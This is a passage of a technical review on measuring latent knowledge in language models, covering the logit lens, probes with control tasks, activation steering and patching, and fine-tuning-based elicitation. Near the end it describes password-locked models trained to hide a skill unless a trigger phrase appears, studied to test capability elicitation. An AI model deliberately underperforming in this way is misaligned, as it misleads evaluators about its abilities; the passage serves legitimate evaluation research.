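Halawi and colleagues set the output of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. On average, this closed 38.9% of the gap between the model's accuracy with correct examples and its accuracy with false ones, and it reduced accuracy with correct examples only slightly. Removing five random heads had little effect. The researchers chose the heads using the toy dataset and tested them on the other 14, so they did not select the heads for their test results. The five heads also raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's, so the researchers call them *false induction heads*, after induction heads, which continue a pattern by copying from earlier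 text.

Removing particular heads shows that they help cause the wrong answers, whereas the lens had shown only that accuracy falls after a certain layer. The removal closed about two-fifths of the gap when all the labels were wrong, but only 15% when half were wrong. Some of the remaining gap may come from the method, since setting a head to zero can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use and cause new errors.

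Copying may also matter less in larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models and compared induction heads with heads that encode the task. Learning from examples depended mostly on the task-encoding heads, especially in the larger models.

### When following the examples is the task

One can reasonably read a prompt with 40 consistently swapped labels as an instruction to swap them. On that reading, "negative" is the correct label for a positive review, and the late layers are following the instruction.

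Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a case where this reading is plainly correct. They gave models sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asked for 3+3, where the intended answer is 7. With 16 examples, Gemma 2 9B got 86% of such questions right. When they replaced the output of six late heads with what those heads produce after ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary total every time.

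This looks much like the GPT-J result. Late heads change an ordinary answer into the one the examples imply, and disabling them brings the ordinary answer back. An evaluator whose answer key contained the ordinary sums would conclude that Gemma had known the answer and then overthought it. The internal evidence cannot show whether the change was a mistake, because that depends on what the prompt writer wanted.

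Halawi and colleagues considered this objection. They argue that if the model were only learning a new code for the classes, it should not matter which words serve as labels. On one dataset of film reviews, they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Early exit beat chance with the real words but not with the letters. This shows that the early layers rely on what "positive" normally means, but not that the model should have used that meaning.

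Their experiments with random labels answer the objection better, because random labels give the model no rule to follow. GPT-J still lost 15 points with 40 such examples, and early exit did better than the full model. These errors are much easier to call execution failures than errors that follow a consistent label swap.

### Results on newer models

Later researchers found the same pattern in other models. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the plain lens fails, and found that accuracy with false examples in the prompt peaked in the earlier layers and then fell to chance. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues report a similar fall in the deeper layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

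Wynn and colleagues also chose the layer by a rule set in advance. Their system stops at the first layer where the probability of the leading label passes a threshold. If no layer reaches it, the model answers without the examples. They set the threshold on one set of questions and tested it on others, where it kept the harm from bad examples within their chosen limit. They had to forbid exits in the first half of the layers, where the leading label often had a high probability but was wrong. On some tasks, no threshold both kept the benefit of good examples and prevented the harm from bad ones.

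Early exit seems to offer newer models little when there are no misleading examples. Ma and colleagues' results include six comparisons on ordinary questions, using three models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. In five of these, the best layer under the plain lens scored within half a point of the full model, even though the researchers chose that layer after seeing the scores. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no reading questions, where the score rose from 63.0% with the full model to 71.9% at layer 29.

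For *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models eight examples that were all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or lower in every model and zero in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11, but by layer 14 it never did. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it.

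The near-perfect scores in the middle layers are weaker evidence than they seem, because Liu scored only descriptions of dogs. If the lens favours "dog" over "cat" at those layers whatever the text says, it will score 100% without any information about the animal. The comparison prompts, which had a balanced mix of labels, also went from about 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end, which is what such a bias would produce. Liu argues that using the same lens on both kinds of prompt controls for bias, but it does so only for the difference between them, not for the claim that both contain the right answer. Running the lens on descriptions of cats would show whether it has this bias.

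Liu also copied internal activations from the balanced prompts into the misleading ones, which restored most of the lost probability of "dog". This shows that the affected layers matter to the error. However, the copied activations came from a prompt with better examples, so they could have supplied information that the model had not computed from the misleading prompt. Unlike Halawi and colleagues, Liu found that removing the heads that most favoured the wrong label did not reduce the errors.

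### Whether the model knew the answer

A simpler way to find out whether these models could do the task is to ask without the examples. When Liu did this, three of the models scored 90–100%. They clearly had the skill, so their failures with misleading examples were execution failures, provided that the ordinary labels were the intended ones. The lens is useful here for locating the failure. Wynn and colleagues' results also favour the simpler test. In an experiment with misleading passages instead of examples, their system sometimes found no confident layer and answered without the passage. That answer was better than the early-exit answer on 71% of those questions.

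The lens matters more when no such retest is possible, but its results then need more careful interpretation. Halawi and colleagues compared only the permitted labels, so "positive" could score higher than "negative" at a layer where neither was a likely next word. They argue that the lens is a stricter test than a probe because it detects the answer only in the form that the model's output step uses, while a probe may detect information in any form. But the model applies that step only after the last layer. In the made-up example, layer 3 receives the numbers (4, 0), not the word "Volvo", and may use them for something else.

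Barez and colleagues make the same point about the logit lens and the tuned lens. An evaluator can also make the opposite error of concluding that a model lacks the right answer because the lens shows no sign of it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns that information a model relies on may not appear as the top token at any layer.

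## Training probes to find knowledge the model does not express

A probe can find information that the logit lens misses, because it learns from labelled examples which patterns in the hidden states correlate with correct answers. This training also makes its results harder to interpret, since the probe may have learned the task from the labels instead of finding the answer in the model.

### How to build a probe

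To build a correctness probe, a researcher collects questions with one correct and one incorrect answer each, and runs the model on every question–answer pair. The researcher saves the hidden state $h$ of the pair's last token and fits a linear classifier to it, usually a logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The list $w$ has one weight for each number in the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts both to bring $p$ close to 1 for correct answers and close to 0 for incorrect ones, while the model stays the same. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical version with a separate classifier for each layer and a development set for choosing the best layer. It reports the average score of the correct answers. That average alone doesn't show whether the probe can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because a probe that scored incorrect answers just as highly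 would get the same average.

The final test needs questions that were not used to build the probe. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a linear classifier can fit a few thousand examples almost perfectly whatever the labels mean. In one check by Gekhman and colleagues, a probe classified 99.9% of its training pairs correctly but only 64.0% of new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

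The source of the wrong answers also affects what the probe learns. If researchers invent them, the model will usually give them a low probability, and the probe may learn to detect improbable answers instead of incorrect ones. If researchers label whatever the model generates, most correct answers will come from questions that are easy for the model and most wrong ones from questions that are hard for it, so the probe may learn to recognise easy questions instead. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model at a high temperature. They did not test how much difference this made.

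### Control tasks

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also notes. In the speech models discussed earlier, for example, replacing some of the information a probe could read rarely changed the answers.

A probe's accuracy may also come partly from what the probe itself has learned, rather than from what the model knows. If a hidden state only identifies a word, a powerful enough classifier can memorise which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to name parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same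 wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, the probe can learn this control task only by memorising the label for each word.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, here 26.0 points, the probe's *selectivity*. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's high score on the real task is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because the network did almost as well on labels that had nothing to do with grammar.

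Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, and barely more accurate than on an untrained version of the network (96.3%). But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, so its accuracy on the second layer depended less on memorising words.

A high control score can come from the hidden states rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the hidden states may contain information useful for the control task even when the labels are random.

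Hewitt and Liang's control depends on the same words appearing in training and testing. A correctness probe tested only on people and companies absent from its training data cannot rely on memorised labels. Gekhman and colleagues separated their training and test data in this way.

### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge relative to a way of scoring answers. For one question $q$, the degree of knowledge is

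$$K_q = \frac{\text{correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

$K$ is the AUC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. For the Volvo B58 question, the tie lowers the result for the probability of "True" from 0.69 to 5/8. Generation probability still gives 3/8 and the probe 8/8. Adjusting the generation probability for the answer's length gives 2/8, because "BMW Group" (0.114) then scores slightly higher than "Volvo" (0.110). A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its internal states gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

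The study covered four kinds of fact: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. These are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer. Each model answered each of about 1,700 test questions 1,000 times, and a larger language model judged the answers. In 64% of questions, the dataset's own answer did not come up, so the researchers added it by hand.

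The probe had a higher average $K$ than the best output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The average relative gap was 40%, which would mean, for example, a $K$ of 0.70 instead of 0.50. The gap was 14% for Llama 3 8B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, it was 12.5%. Because the gap varied so much between models, the 40% average is a poor guide to the gap in another model.

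The best output-based score was always the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct, so the gap does not come merely from comparing the probe with generation. In Llama, this score recovered most of what the probe found. But the probe was trained on 2,000 questions about the same four kinds of fact, while the output-based scores had no training, and this may explain some of the gap.

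The probe could not have done well just by remembering facts. The researchers used different people, companies and works in the two sets, and classifiers trained only on the text of the same training pairs scored between 49% and 51% on new pairs.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the true answer was added to the samples, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in about one in six of these questions, or 9% of all questions. The 9% falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the true answer also had a generation probability below 1%.

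With six candidates, as in the Volvo question, a random ordering would also put the true answer first one time in six. But questions about a spouse averaged more than 200 judged answers each, so chance can explain few of the successes there. A useful further control would be to add a plausible wrong answer that the model had never generated, such as Scania for the bus, and count how often the probe ranked it first.

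Even if the ranking is sound, it measures recognition. Someone else supplied "Volvo Buses", and the probe only had to score it above the model's own guesses. Production is harder, because the model has to find the answer among everything it could write. The results of choosing the highest-scoring answer show the difference (accuracy in %):

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
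|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent of 1,000 answers | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Probe's choice | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's choice, true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among sampled answers | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe improved average accuracy by 2.5 points when it could choose only from the model's answers, and by 10.8 points when the researchers added the correct answer to the options. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained only one point from the probe's choices, partly because $K$ depends on how highly every correct wording is ranked, whereas choosing an answer requires only one correct wording at the top. A large gap in $K$ therefore doesn't mean a developer could easily make the model more accurate.

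The 9% of questions are execution failures by the decodability standard, but knowledge failures by a recoverability standard that allows 1,000 samples from this prompt. The prompt asked for the answer alone, so some of the missing answers might appear if the model reasoned first.

### Choosing among answers the model did produce

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers per question from a model and used a probe to select one of them. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe selected "Blaenavon", the correct answer.

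On trivia questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once, the probe chose correctly 53% of the time. The model's most likely answer was right 11% of the time, and an answer picked at random from the 30 was right 15% of the time. That random baseline may be too low. A random choice among the distinct answers would be a better comparison. With two towns to choose from, it would pick "Blaenavon" half the time instead of one time in 30.

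Accuracy over all questions avoids selecting the cases where the model's usual answer was wrong (results in %):

| Model | Questions | Most likely token at each step | Majority of 30 answers | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 63 | 67 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Arithmetic problems | 55 | 57 | 70 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | WinoBias (pronouns) | 77 | 77 | 79 |
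| Mistral-7B, base version | TriviaQA | 63 | 65 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B, base version | Arithmetic problems | 25 | 49 | 60 |
| Mistral-7B, base version | WinoBias (pronouns) | 69 | 62 | 83 |

The probe's results range from 3 points worse than a majority vote to 21 points better. Where the probe helps, the right answer was among the samples and the hidden states helped identify it. That is better evidence of an execution failure than ranking a supplied answer, although this method would also count a lucky guess among the 30 samples.

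Orgad and colleagues also found that how well a probe works depends on which token it reads. Most earlier probes used the last token of the response or of the prompt. On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct's answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital, had an AUC of 0.85. The best score from the logits had an AUC of 0.75 and a probe on the last token had 0.71, so testing only the last token would have suggested that the hidden states added nothing.

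When Orgad and colleagues trained one of these probes on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the logits unless the two tasks needed similar skills. The researchers reported the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, which cannot fall below 0.5, so the many values above 0.5 do not by themselves show that the probes transferred. The results give little support to the idea that models have one general internal signal of truth.

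### Would another model's hidden states do as well?

A probe applied at the end of the question already had an AUC of 0.76. Mistral had not yet written any answer, so the probe could not have been evaluating one. It may have detected that Mistral was about to recall the fact, or only that the question was easy.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states, and others used those of different models reading the same question. If only the difficulty of the question mattered, another model's hidden states should work just as well.

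Across three factual and two mathematical datasets, probes trained on other models' states mostly predicted a model's success as well as probes trained on its own. Gemma 2 9B's own states predicted its success slightly better on factual questions, but they were also the best at predicting other models' success, so they may just represent questions better.

However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Signs that Llama will succeed therefore usually predict Gemma's success too, which could hide any private information about Gemma. Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Probes using each model's own states now did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%, but had no advantage on mathematical ones.

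The 5% is a share of the distance between the other probe's AUC and a perfect 1. In a version of the test that added a larger model, most of the factual gains were between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUC. Gemma's gain of 0.034 on trivia questions was 6.8% of the remaining distance. This implies AUCs of about 0.53 for the probe on its own states and 0.50 for the best alternative, both too low to be much use for predicting individual answers.

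The test also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. When the two models disagree, a sign in Llama's internal states that Llama will succeed leads to the wrong prediction for Gemma. This may explain some of Gemma's advantage. But such a sign would itself be private information about Llama, so the result still suggests that some private information exists for factual questions.

Much of the rest seems to be familiarity with the topic. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns. On factual questions, probes on the model's hidden states for these words kept 54–75% of their above-chance performance. A hidden state can therefore indicate that a model will probably fail on an obscure subject, even if the state doesn't contain the right answer. This objection applies less to *Inside-Out*, which compares answers to the same question and so holds difficulty constant.

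### When the labels teach the task

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) found that probes were much more accurate than the models' own answers, but a simple control accounts for much of the gap. They labeled each user request by whether it needed outside information, whether it required processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changed something, such as a booking. Probes on four models got all three labels right for 92.5–94.8% of requests. When given the definitions and four examples, the models got all three right for 54–69%.

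A classifier based on the words and word pairs in the request scored 83% without using any of the models. One that also used short strings of characters scored 86%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own labels scored 68% and the probe scored 94%, so the second text classifier closed 18 of the 26 points between them. Like the probe, this classifier had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, so most of the gap could come from learning how the researchers applied their labels.

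The probes found information beyond the wording of the requests. On requests with misleading words, such as one involving a report titled "Current Stock" that already contains the figure the user wants, they scored 58–62%, compared with 36–39% for the text classifiers. But the drop from about 94% suggests that the probes also relied on surface clues. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when choosing tools.

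### Controls for a probing claim

Each of these other explanations for a probe's success needs its own control.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe memorised its training examples | Test it on new people, companies and works; if items must recur, add a random-label task |
| The wording gives the label away | Train a classifier on the text alone, with the same labels |
| The probe detects easy questions | Compare several answers to the same question |
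| Any similar model's hidden states would do | Train the same probe on another model's states |
| The output probabilities already contain the information | Compare the probe with the best score based on them |
| An incidental feature predicts the label | Shuffle the labels among examples that share that feature |

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example of the last control. The probes predicted which hidden states from written reasoning would recover an answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The control probes were trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUCs were 0.26 to 0.28 higher on average, so position alone did not explain their performance.

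The labels also need checking by hand. Gekhman and colleagues reviewed 1,080 of their judge's decisions and estimated that exact matching would have missed 60–81% of the correct answers, depending on the kind of fact. The judge missed almost no correct answers, but about 9% of the manufacturer answers it accepted were wrong. One such error can change whether a model appears to rank every correct answer first. Testing on new material may not expose bad labels. Villuri and colleagues found that a false signal from crude grading persisted in their transfer tests.

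## Testing whether an intervention brings the right answer out

To test whether a model can use an answer that a probe finds in its hidden states, an evaluator changes something inside the model and checks whether the output improves. If a small change that carries no information about the answer makes the output correct, the model must already have had the information it needed.

It can be hard to judge whether a change carries information. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem for prompts. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test of whether it can translate French words, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. Other interventions can also supply the answers. A small change that stays the same for every question is safer, because it can't contain hundreds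 of different answers. The new threshold that improved Qwen3-0.6B's logic scores was a single number, and removing five of GPT-J's attention heads supplied no answers.

Even a fixed intervention can give misleading results on yes-or-no tasks. A strong enough push towards YES corrects every case where the model wrongly answered NO, whether or not the model could tell which cases called for YES. The evaluator must also count the correct answers that the intervention makes wrong.

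### Steering, patching and fine-tuning

*Activation steering* adds the same vector $v$ to the model's hidden state for every question. To compute $v$, the researcher runs the model on true and false statements, averages each group's hidden states at some layer, and subtracts the false average from the true one. While the model answers new questions, the researcher replaces each hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researcher also tries a random vector of the same length as a control, since any disturbance will change some answers.

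*Activation patching* copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. The researcher saves the state at a chosen layer and token while the model answers one prompt correctly. The researcher then runs a prompt on which the model fails, replaces the state at the matching layer and token with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers.

As in Liu's experiment, the copied state may contain the answer. If the evaluator copied a state from a question about another Volvo bus into the question about the B58, Gemma might output "Volvo" only because that name was in the copied state. A state from a question about a Scania bus could supply the information that the product is a bus, but not that Volvo makes it. A switch from "BMW" to "Volvo" would then be much better evidence that the right answer was already stored in Gemma.

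In *light fine-tuning*, the researcher adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers to a few questions more probable, then tests the model on other questions. This tests recoverability, with the training as the stated amount of help. The training can also teach the skill, so a correct answer afterward doesn't prove that the model already had it.

### Steering towards truthful answers

An early steering experiment came from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, and trained a probe on the output of each attention head. They then changed the output $x_h$ of the heads whose probes were most accurate:

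$$x_h' = x_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $\theta_h$ is the direction from false answers to true ones, and $\sigma_h$ is how much the head's output normally varies along it.

Steering doubled the score of Alpaca, a 2023 model based on LLaMA-7B, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would never say anything false. Dividing the score by the share of truthful answers shows that about 98% of Alpaca's answers remained informative. For Vicuna, a similar model, that share fell from 93% to 84%, so some of its gain in truthfulness may have come from answering fewer questions.

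In a comparison of directions on LLaMA-7B, steering along the truthful direction raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a random direction raised it only to 31.2%, so the choice of direction mattered. Steering changed how the model ranked answers much less than what it wrote, since the share of multiple-choice questions on which it gave the true answer the highest probability rose only from 25.7% to 28.8%.

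Li and colleagues also applied the direction, without refitting it, to questions from other datasets. Scores rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. These gains were smaller than those on TruthfulQA, but they are better evidence that steering brings out answers the model already knew. The direction's training data did not include the answers to these questions. When both methods used the same amount of data on TruthfulQA, putting worked examples in the prompt did better than steering (49.5% against 43.5%).

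### Missed hazards in clinical messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct model errors that could harm patients. They gave models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

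That subtraction mixes two different measures, because the share of hazards flagged depends on a threshold and AUC does not. A fair comparison would hold the false-alarm rate equal, at the model's 15.6%, but the paper does not make one. However, the probe's accuracy was 96.25%, so it made only 15 errors in 400 cases. If all 15 were missed hazards, the probe still found 129 of the 144, or 90%, and if all 15 were false alarms, its false-alarm rate was still only 6%. So the probe had a lower false-alarm rate than the model and found at least 44 percentage points more of the hazards.

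Much of that difference came from the scoring. The researchers searched each response for phrases such as "call your doctor", so they missed advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined search, the model's detection rate was 72.9%. About 40 of the 79 supposed misses were therefore adequate answers whose wording the first search didn't cover, and the probe's lead is smaller but still at least 16 points.

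It is also unclear how much of the probe's success reflects the model's understanding. The AUC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would be right 80% of the time, with an AUC of 0.83. The probe did better than that, but vocabulary and style could still explain much of its score. Training and testing it only on physician-written cases would remove the difference in source.

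Basu and colleagues then tried four interventions. The first was a concept edit in Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts, which a user can set to chosen values. The other three used Qwen. One of them relied on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a hidden state into features, only a few of which should be active at once. The last two added a direction to the hidden state, equal to the average state for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. The paper calls one of these "activation patching", but it is steering in the sense used here. The table shows the strongest reported result for each intervention, except that it omits a variant of the concept edit that corrected 19 cases and spoiled 24.

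| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control (corrected, lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Raising 20 autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | 3, 9 (at strength 5) |

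The concept edits spoiled more answers than they corrected and did no better than random edits. At strength 1, the two concept directions corrected six answers and spoiled six at layer 22, and corrected five and spoiled five at layer 23. A random direction corrected seven and spoiled seven. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with steering, because the researchers sampled the original answers at temperature 1 but took the most likely tokens when steering.

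The stronger directions had a net benefit, but this is weak evidence that Qwen had recognised the hazards. The researchers computed the directions from the same cases they tested them on. Some corrections may also have been only changes in wording that the keyword search accepted. And the counts cover only hazards, so they would not show whether the model had simply become more likely to flag any message, including harmless ones.

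Failed edits are no easier to interpret, because the model may lack the answer or the edit may be a poor one. The autoencoder was trained on only 62,662 tokens and had an average of 1,455 features active at once, so its lack of effect may be due more to the autoencoder than to the model. Basu and colleagues suggest that steering during a run has fundamental limits, but they tested only two models on one task, which isn't enough to establish that. Their proposal to use the probe as a separate alarm for human reviewers doesn't depend on this claim.

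### Passing the probe's choice to the model

Park, Pyun and Jo reached the opposite result on multiple-choice questions in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They trained two probes on the hidden state just before the model answers. The *knowledge probe* predicts the correct option, and the *prediction probe* predicts the option the model will choose. Their correction, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe. Leaving out constants, it is

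$$h' = h + W_p\,(W_p^\top W_p)^{-1}(s_k - s_p)$$

where $s_k$ and $s_p$ are the two probes' lists of scores and $W_p$ holds the prediction probe's weights. Suppose the knowledge probe scores options A and B at 3 and 1, and the prediction probe scores them at 0 and 2. The edit moves the state so that the prediction probe also reads 3 and 1, and the later layers continue from there. In practice, Park and colleagues could also amplify the knowledge probe's scores.

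These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when they edited six layers (accuracy in %):

| Questions | Unedited | Fixed steering direction | KAPPA | Knowledge probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7 | 62.3 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 59.9 | 65.8 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| BBH (algorithmic tasks) | 45.1 | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 32.6 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

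Qwen 2.5 7B gained less, rising from 58.8% to 64.1% on TruthfulQA. On tests of academic knowledge, the knowledge probe was barely more accurate than either model, so the edit had few additional right answers to bring out.

KAPPA can raise accuracy much more than the clinical interventions did partly because its adjustment varies with each question. In effect, it passes the later layers the option that the knowledge probe scores highest, and that probe was trained on the correct answers. On the stereotype questions, "undetermined" is correct about half the time, while Llama chose it in 13–27% of cases and the probes chose it in 38–51%. A probe could improve on the model just by learning from the labels how often that option is right. The fixed direction, which cannot convey a separate choice for each question, achieved only about a third of KAPPA's gain on the first two tests.

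A useful control would train the knowledge probe on wrong answers. If KAPPA steered the model toward that probe's answers just as easily, its success would show that the model's output can be steered through its hidden state, but not that the model knew the right answers. Another check is to use probes trained on a different dataset. Most of these transfers had little effect, though probes from TruthfulQA raised agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points. When Qwen wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA without any options, KAPPA raised accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

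The word problems show that an intervention can fail to bring out a skill the model clearly has. Qwen chose the right option 47.8% of the time when it had to answer immediately, and KAPPA raised this to 49.6% at best. When Qwen could write out a solution, it scored 91.6% with no edit. The hidden state before a direct answer probably didn't yet contain the result, so neither the probe nor the edit could recover it.

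### Unlocking a skill that is known to be there

Researchers can use password-locked models to test whether fine-tuning brings out a skill, because they already know the models have it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and compared the results with the scores the locked models got with the password.

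On programming and mathematics problems, which require long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the models needed a few hundred. A one-letter answer gives much less information about how to behave than a full solution, and it is easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked performance in others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

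Fine-tuning recovered less performance when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B itself, but often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many answers they saw. An evaluator who uses a weaker model's answers as demonstrations could therefore underestimate a stronger model. Models that had to explain bugs in code also fell short after training on the reference explanations. They recovered fully when the demonstrations came from the strong model they had originally learned to imitate, probably because they could reproduce its style more easily.

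When they had no demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. This worked for code as long as the locked model sometimes produced a good answer by chance. It worked less well in mathematics when the model was imitating a weaker model that almost never solved a problem, and it failed when the locked model produced random tokens. If reinforcement learning fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the skill is missing, because training can only reinforce answers the model produces.

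Results from a toy task support the earlier concern that an artificial lock is unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues compared small models that learned the lock from the start with ones that learned it afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to recover, though the total was still small. The experiments also tested skills the models had trained on heavily, and a skill learned incidentally might be harder to bring out.

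### Telling release from teaching

Fine-tuning can improve a model by releasing a skill it had or by teaching it a new one, and the final score may be the same. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs along the way:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

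Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits needed to encode example $i$'s answer just before the model trains on it, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave that answer. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits needed to encode a new answer after training. The difference is the *excess description length* (EDL).

Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions. A model that guesses evenly has a log loss of 2 bits per answer, and a trained model has a log loss of 0.1 bits.

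| What happens in training | Total cost of the 100 answers | 100 × final cost | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cost drops to 0.1 after one example | 11.9 | 10 | 1.9 bits |
| The cost falls steadily over all 100 | about 105 | 10 | about 95 bits |
| The labels are random, so the cost stays at 2 | 200 | 200 | 0 bits |

The first two models end up performing equally well, but the first absorbed about a fiftieth as much information. The answer to a four-option question supplies at most 2 bits, which is too little to build a skill but enough to choose between skills the model already has. As Donoway and colleagues point out, the expected answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one demonstration may show the model which one the evaluator wants.

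EDL must be interpreted together with the improvement in performance, since random labels also give a value near zero. It also depends on the training procedure, so a low learning rate could make releasing an existing ability look like teaching a new one. Early examples often teach the model a format, such as starting with "The answer is", so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

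Experiments support the general idea. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to elicit it. Controlled experiments linked this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10–100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, which leaves little room for a new skill. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Ten thousand hold 20 kilobytes, so the small size of the change is weaker evidence that the model already had the skill.

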